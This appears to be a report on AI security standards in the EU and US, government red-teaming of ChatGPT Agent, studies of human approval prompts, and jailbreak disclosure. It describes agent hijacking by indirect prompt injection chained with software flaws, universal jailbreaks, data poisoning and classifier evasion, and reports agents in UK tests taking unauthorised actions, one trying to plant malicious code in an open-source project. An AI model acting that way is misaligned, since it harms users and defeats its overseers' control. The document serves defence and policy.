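Most standards are voluntary and have no special legal status. A harmonised standard acquires one in five steps:

1. The European Commission requests a standard to support a particular law.
2. A technical committee writes a draft, and the national standards bodies collect comments on it in a public enquiry.
3. The national bodies approve the text, normally in a formal vote, and the standard is ready to publish.
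4. The Commission checks the standard against its request and the law.
5. The Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The last step, the citation, creates the presumption of conformity, which means that a provider that follows the cited standard counts as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers may comply in other ways, but then they have to show that their measures are good enough. According to the European Commission, following the standard has no such legal effect before the citation. Member states and the European Parliament can object even after the citation, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

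EN 304 223 is a European standard but not a harmonised one under the AI Act, because the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, to write the harmonised standards. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standards. This does not oblige companies to follow the standard, and those that do get no presumption of conformity.

prEN 18282 had not completed the third step by late October 2026. The enquiry began in May, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives 30 July as the end of the Danish consultation. A catalogue entry for CEN and CENELEC's draft, from June, planned publication for 12 January 2027. In a timeline updated on 21 October, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only the standard on quality management had come out and that the others were still in development.

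The draft may be published without a formal vote. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional procedure for the delayed AI standards, which lets them publish directly after a positive enquiry result and leave the comments for the next version. This would save time, but a weakness that commenters pointed out could remain in the first edition. If commenters asked for more on generative models, for example, providers might have to wait for the second edition to get it.

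The Commission's check is demanding. Its reviewers' criteria include that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests should be reproducible. The allowance for justified alternatives may conflict with the first criterion. When officials reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission also ruled out using the existing international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's quality management duty, partly because "risk" has a different meaning in that standard.

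### Why the high-risk duties moved to 2027 and 2028

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the AI standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, so providers would have had to comply before the standards for doing so were finished.

EU lawmakers responded in mid-2026 with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It delayed the duties for standalone high-risk systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products, such as machinery, by a year, to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament notes that the law lists the late standards and the slow creation of national enforcement authorities among the reasons for the delay.

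Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only gained time. A later deadline makes the high-risk requirements easier to meet only if providers use the extra time to work with finished standards, and they may not have much of it. If CEN and CENELEC publish prEN 18282 on 12 January 2027, less than eleven months will remain before the first deadline, and the Commission's check will take up part of that.

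If the Commission finds a standard unsatisfactory, it can write its own technical rules, called "common specifications". It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no plans to do so yet. It might instead issue guidance to fill the gaps.

None of these dates apply to the example company as long as its assistant only searches documents and handles mail. If the company started using the assistant to rank job applicants, the assistant would probably become a high-risk system. The developer of the rented model has separate duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for those duties. Developers can follow a code of practice, but it gives no presumption of conformity.

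### NIST's guidance and ISO/IEC 27090

In the United States, NIST's approach is voluntary. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The profile covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI.

The control overlays that NIST proposed in August 2025 are more specific. Each overlay selects controls from NIST's large existing catalogue, which US federal agencies use, and adapts them to one kind of system, such as a generative assistant, a single agent or a group of agents. Overlays suit the example company better than a general baseline because an agent that sends mail needs different controls from a chatbot with no tools.

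The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have their own project, ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. In May 2026 CEN and CENELEC still cited it as a draft international standard, but they had already adapted its definition of data poisoning for prEN 18282.

| Document | Status | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | Adopted in December 2025 | No presumption of conformity |
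| prEN 18282 | Still in development in October 2026 | Presumption of conformity, once cited |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft in December 2025 | Voluntary |
| NIST's control overlays | Proposed in August 2025 | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Draft in May 2026 | Voluntary |

A voluntary document can still become binding through a contract. If a large customer buys only from suppliers that follow NIST's overlays, other suppliers have a strong reason to adopt them, whatever the law requires. The European route adds legal certainty, but providers have had to wait years for it.

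### The argument for shared standards

Supporters of shared standards expect them to make AI safer to adopt in four ways: companies would use the same terms for the same threats, each party would know its duties, tests of different products would be comparable, and buyers could then choose secure products without being experts. An article in The European Files adds that standards build public trust and stop the European market from splitting into national ones. Each of the four expected benefits has a weak point.

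### Common terms in overlapping documents

The two standards do not always define terms the same way, which limits their use as a shared vocabulary. ETSI's EN 304 223 defines data poisoning as putting malicious data into training datasets. CEN and CENELEC's prEN 18282 also includes tampering with data that a system retrieves while running. A false price list in the example company's files is therefore data poisoning under prEN 18282 but not under EN 304 223. If the company asked whether a product protected against data poisoning, a supplier using the ETSI definition could honestly say yes while doing nothing about the price list.

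The number of documents makes such differences hard to avoid. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists 18 published standards and another 35 in development from the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC as of July 2026, and 44 published and 48 in development from the AI committee of ISO and IEC. These figures leave out ETSI and NIST. One of the European documents in preparation is an overview of how the standards for the AI Act relate to one another.

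Most companies need only a few of these documents. A contract between one buyer and one supplier can remove the ambiguity by naming a standard and its version. A supplier with customers in several markets still has to work out how the requirements in different documents match, and a small supplier has fewer people to do it.

### Assigned duties and box-ticking

Accountability gaps are a known risk of AI agents, and EN 304 223 closes some of them by specifying who must act. For example, when a developer changes a model, the system operator has to tell end-users before the update, and the developer should help the operator test the new version. If the example company's assistant started behaving oddly after an update, the company could not claim that testing was solely the developer's responsibility.

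The usual objection to security standards is that companies will complete the paperwork without improving their security. EN 304 223 leaves room for this because it directs operators to apply controls in line with their costs and risk tolerance, so a company with a high tolerance can justify doing very little. A company can also meet a training requirement by holding an annual session on AI threats, even if employees pay no attention.

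This objection applies more to some provisions than to others. A buyer can check a published hash in seconds and can see from the settings whether an assistant can delete records, but it is much harder to check whether a threat analysis was thorough. Buyers can reduce box-ticking by asking for evidence, such as the list of the assistant's permissions, instead of a statement that the supplier has a permissions policy. Even if a company has met a duty only on paper, the duty means that investigators have someone to question after an incident.

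### Comparable tests without a pass mark

ETSI EN 304 223 requires developers to test every system before release and operators to test it again before deployment. It does not set a maximum attack success rate, a minimum number of attempts or a type of attacker. A supplier could meet the requirement with either a fixed list of attacks or an adaptive attacker, so two products that follow the standard may differ greatly in how well they resist attack.

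prEN 18282 may do better, since its stated scope includes "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure achieves its goal. But its section on acceptance criteria shares a single page with four other headings. That leaves little room for numerical limits on each threat.

There are good reasons not to set one maximum attack success rate for all products. Attackers improve, so a limit that was demanding in 2026 could be easy to meet, or meaningless, by 2028. Developers would also tune their products to the official test, as they have with fixed lists of injections. The same success rate can also be harmless in one product and unacceptable in another. If 5% of injections succeed, a company whose assistant can only draft text gets some bad drafts, while a company whose assistant makes payments could lose a lot of money.

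A standard could instead specify what a test report must contain: who attacked the system, what they knew about its defences, how many attempts they had, whether they could revise their attacks, and how often they succeeded. The example company could then compare two suppliers and set its own limit. The draft's rules on the attacker's knowledge cover part of this. ETSI has also written a specification, TS 104 216, for assessing whether a system meets EN 304 223.

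### Easier purchasing and the influence of large firms

The example company cannot afford to hire hundreds of attackers to test an assistant before buying it, but it can ask whether the supplier follows EN 304 223. Under the standard, a company that works with an outside provider has to carry out due diligence and should make sure the provider follows the standard too. One large buyer can therefore spread the requirements to its suppliers and their suppliers.

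Who writes the requirements therefore matters. Large firms can afford to send experts to years of meetings, and they may favour rules they already meet but smaller competitors would find expensive. In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the writing of the AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and to make consultants disclose their clients.

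The European Commission replied that technical standards need industry's expertise and that companies are their main users. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts on the AI committee. An association of small businesses leads the group that writes the standards on risk and quality management. The EU also helps fund participation through grants for work on standards of all kinds, which average €1.65 million a year for that association and €1.37 million for a consumer organisation.

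These figures only partly address the complaint. A count of experts does not measure influence, because an expert whom a company pays to work on a draft full-time will usually shape it more than a volunteer who attends a few meetings. The "independents" might also include consultants with large clients. Outsiders cannot check, because the committee's online membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The Commission says it does not have that information either.

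The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. It concluded that the Commission properly reviews the substance of the standards before approving them, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. Publishing the affiliations would take little effort and would settle much of the argument, since it would show whether large firms dominate the groups that matter.

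### Standards that arrive late

All four benefits depend on a standard arriving while it is still useful. European standards take six years on average, and in October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to reduce this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would set clearer deadlines and let companies use interim results to support their claims of conformity. If prEN 18282 appears in January 2027, it will have taken about three years and eight months from the Commission's first request, which is faster than the four-year target but too slow for the AI Act's original deadline.

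Attacks change much faster than standards, but a standard stays useful longer if it describes duties instead of particular attacks. ETSI's rule on permissions does not mention prompt injection, but it is one of the best measures against it and will probably remain useful against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The list of named attacks in the same document was incomplete on the day ETSI adopted it. Detailed advice on current attacks fits better in documents that can be revised every year, such as OWASP's list. CEN and CENELEC plan to start on the next versions of their AI standards as soon as they publish the first.

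### Whether standards reduce incidents

The strongest support for standards would be evidence that companies following them have fewer incidents. It is too early to expect this for either European document, since EN 304 223 is a year old and prEN 18282 is unfinished. Even with several years of data, simply comparing adopters with other companies would be misleading, because companies that take security seriously are more likely to adopt a standard. Researchers would do better to follow the same companies before and after adoption, and to compare them with similar companies that adopted later.

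In the meantime, known cases can be checked against the requirements. In the example company's leakage scenario, the assistant searched with an account that could open every file. Provision 5.1.2-6 forbids that, since the assistant does not need one employee's access to answer another employee's question. But in the EchoLeak case, Copilot needed access to mail and files to do its job, so Microsoft could have met the rule on permissions and still had the flaw. The requirement for hashes would not have stopped the October attack on LiteLLM either.

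## The joint test of ChatGPT Agent, and security work across disciplines

A standard can require a company to test its system, but the flaws testers find depend on what they know. In July 2025 a US government team found a way to take over OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent by combining flaws in ordinary software with an attack on the model.

ChatGPT Agent, released that month, can browse websites, run code and read connected accounts such as Google Drive. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of NIST) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested it under voluntary agreements with OpenAI. CAISI mainly looked for security flaws in the agent. UK AISI tried to get past the safeguards against using it to develop biological weapons.

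### What the two institutes found

The details come from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An early version of the agent, then the released product | Prototype safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policies, the safety monitors' reasoning |
| Findings | Two new software flaws, exploitable in combination with agent hijacking | More than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports |
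| Success rate | About 50% for the complete attack | Not reported |
| Repair | Within one business day | Repeated fixes between May and August |

Under certain conditions, CAISI's attack would have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites they had logged in to. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts the 50% figure covers.

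UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports seven such attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI patched all of them. UK AISI also found settings that let harmful content enter or leave the system unchecked. According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards much stronger by the end of testing. By then, developing a universal attack set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user, though it had switched off bans for the testers.

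The institutes' statements are much shorter. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the work identified security issues, and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that its testers had access to non-public tools and safeguard details. Neither gives figures, so the success rate and repair time come only from OpenAI.

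Both institutes have continued this work. CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The same month, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that a UK AISI team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

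### Why CAISI needed two kinds of knowledge

CAISI first thought the two software flaws were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. (CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this mistake to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's account attributes it to CAISI.) CAISI then found that it could get past those protections by hijacking the agent, which means using indirect prompt injection to control what it does.

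A specialist in conventional software security might have found both flaws and reported them as minor. That judgement would have been reasonable for a program that does only what its code specifies, but an attacker can steer an agent with text. A specialist in agent hijacking might have made the agent misbehave without discovering that the software flaws could then give an attacker control of the whole computer. In an attack tree, hijacking the agent and exploiting the flaws would form an "and" branch, because the attack needs both.

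EchoLeak also combined injected text with ordinary web-security gaps, and a single security company found it. The knowledge therefore doesn't have to come from several organisations, or even several people, as long as someone examines the model and the software together.

### Whether people read what they approve

ChatGPT Agent asks the user to confirm certain actions before it takes them. In OpenAI's tests, it asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, and in at least 99.9% of cases involving payments, document permissions or high-stakes messages. These figures don't measure how often the user notices a problem. That is a subject for human-factors research, which studies how people use systems and make mistakes with them.

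Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To measure carelessness directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

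An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16, so human review added even less to the classifier than the testers' low success rate suggests. Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default. The testers were also not working on their own code, and developers with something to lose might pay more attention.

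The design of the approval prompt also matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged twelve requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent had built the attached file from the raw invoices. The tool, the recipient and the file name all looked normal, so a prompt that showed only the next step hid the problem.

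| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, and Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory.

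The worked risk assessment assumed that employees would stop 70% of injections by approving each message to an outsider. With the measured rates and the same invented costs, approval looks less attractive:

| Basis for the estimate | Attacks stopped | Loss prevented | Yearly cost | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 70% | €42,000 | €5,000 | €37,000 |
| Hossain and colleagues' best prompt | 75.8% | €45,500 | €11,100 | €34,400 |
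| Their short description | 45% | €27,000 | €5,400 | €21,600 |
| Anthropic's testers (at 15 seconds per message) | 13.6% | €8,200 | €5,000 | €3,200 |

Stopping outside messages would save €34,000, so approval is clearly better only under the original assumption. Even Hossain and colleagues' figures are probably too favourable, because half of their requests were unsafe, while very few of the company's messages would be.

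When the assistant asks for approval, it should show where any attachment came from and who will receive it. Asking too often can lead people to turn approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

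### Law, purchasing and the size of a harm

Lawyers can tell security staff which evidence to keep. If the assistant emails customers' letters to a stranger, the company may have to notify a regulator and the customers, so it will need to know whose letters were sent. An engineer who restores the system immediately might delete the only record of this. But if a tester makes an image model produce child sexual abuse material, even possessing the result may be a crime, so the tester needs legal advice before the test starts.

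The purchasing department can decide whether to buy from a supplier with no way to receive reports of flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, studied 264 suppliers and found that 36% had no public reporting channel. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Acceptance varied by type of flaw, from 90% for model extraction and 71% for prompt injection to 27% for jailbreaks. Before it signs, when it has the most bargaining power, the example company could require a contract to name a contact for reports of prompt injection, set a deadline for a first reply and oblige the supplier to warn customers about serious flaws.

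Experts in the relevant field can judge how much harm an answer would do. OpenAI recruited 16 testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety to attack ChatGPT Agent. They made 179 submissions, including 110 that they believed showed unsafe behaviour. After the submissions were scored with guidance from a subject expert, 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. The scores helped OpenAI decide which failures it had to deal with before release. A security engineer could have confirmed that a safeguard had failed, but probably couldn't have judged whether the answer would help someone make a weapon.

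### How people report flaws in AI systems

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the supplier, which gets time to fix it before anyone publishes the details. The disclosure of EchoLeak followed this pattern. If a flaw affects several suppliers, a coordinator can inform them all. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this for ordinary software since 1988.

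AI flaws are harder to handle this way. The research centre CSET points out that a machine-learning model is shaped by data, not a programmer's logic, so a flaw can be easy to exploit but hard to locate. The developer may have no faulty line of code to correct, and a new filter or further training may stop only some versions of an attack. Outsiders may also not know whether the model or the application around it failed. If an injection made the example company's assistant leak a contract, the company should report it to both the model's developer and the supplier of the mail tool.

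The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, describes universal jailbreaks as a coordination problem, not a bug in one supplier's product. Yet whoever finds one often has to contact each company separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Most had a field for the model's name but none for its exact version or how the reporter had used it, details that developers need to reproduce a flaw.

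Terminology is another obstacle. Participants in a January 2026 NIST workshop also raised the need for consistent AI terms (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026), in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*).

Some jailbreak reports get no useful answer. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, and received only an automated reply. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) suggest that developers may fear that a written record of a risk could help someone sue them. The two also say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks, and that both companies' programmes for biological and other weapons risks require broad confidentiality agreements.

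### What the proposals would change

In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI welcomed public programmes for reporting ways around AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two organisations advised developers to define what counts as a valid report, fix known weaknesses before launch, and make each report easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that sorting reports takes considerable work and that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer.

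FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, would let someone who finds a flaw send one form to several developers, coordinators and databases. Only six fields are required. Early in the form, reporters are asked whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form directs them to the proper authorities instead of accepting the evidence.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting flaw reports in one place could attract attackers. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, but each additional recipient could leak an unpatched flaw. FLARE-AI also has not yet been shown to increase reporting or speed up repairs.

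Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept jailbreak reports all year, publish how they grade them, and let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected developer, and publish statistics on repair times. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, so he knows the problem well but has an interest in how developers treat outside testers.

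Anthropic already accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5 without a confidentiality agreement and lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other developers. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work and don't suit ordinary disclosure programmes. That is a good reason not to promise a complete fix within 90 days, but it doesn't justify refusing reports, because Google could still block the reported version while working on the wider problem.

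### Objections to working across disciplines

Involving more people can slow decisions. A company that needs approval from security, legal and purchasing staff will take longer to launch an assistant than one that asks a single manager. OpenAI's one-day repair shows that outside testers need not delay an urgent fix, but not how long several departments take to agree. The company can limit the delay by settling some questions in advance. For example, its lawyers could decide which logs to preserve, so that the engineer on duty can cut off the assistant's mail access during an attack without calling a meeting.

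Shared work can also make it unclear who is responsible when one organisation builds a model and another tests it. In July 2026, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests. According to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, 17 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had unrestricted internet access and their cyber safeguards were off. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

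OpenAI says UK AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. In October, UK AISI described changes to its test security and the work still to do. The best answer to the objection is to name one person before each test to control the agent's internet access, with the authority to stop the run. Other specialists can advise without sharing that authority.

Confidentiality is a harder problem, because the access that makes testers effective would also be valuable to an attacker. UK AISI, for example, saw OpenAI's internal policies and its monitors' reasoning. Developers can limit the risk of a leak by sharing such information in stages and on controlled machines, but they cannot remove it. Secrecy also prevents readers from checking results such as CAISI's 50% figure, because the details behind it are missing. Once a flaw is fixed, developers and testers could at least publish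 the number of attempts and the testers' level of access without explaining the attack.

Competition law can restrict what rival companies tell each other. Describing a flaw and its fix to a rival is easier to defend than discussing prices or release dates, and an independent coordinator could pass on the technical details without putting the companies in direct contact. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members that include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The agreement shows that rivals consider some sharing possible, but it does not establish that every exchange is lawful. Lawyers should therefore set the limits before engineers share anything, including signs of distillation.

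The evidence is the weakest part of the argument for multidisciplinary work, because it consists of individual cases that the participants chose to publish. Collaborations that found nothing may never have been announced. The successful ones also had advantages besides mixed expertise. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits deep access and repeated testing. The institutes could try attacks on unprotected models first and see live scores from the classifiers they were trying to evade. A team from a single discipline might also have found more flaws with the same advantages.

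CAISI's case shows that some attacks require knowledge from two fields, but not how often such attacks occur or whether a mixed team is the most efficient way to find them. Researchers could find out by giving mixed and single-discipline teams the same product, access and working hours. They should keep a separate count of attacks that combine several flaws, because a mixed team might find fewer flaws overall but still be the only one to discover how to take over the computer.
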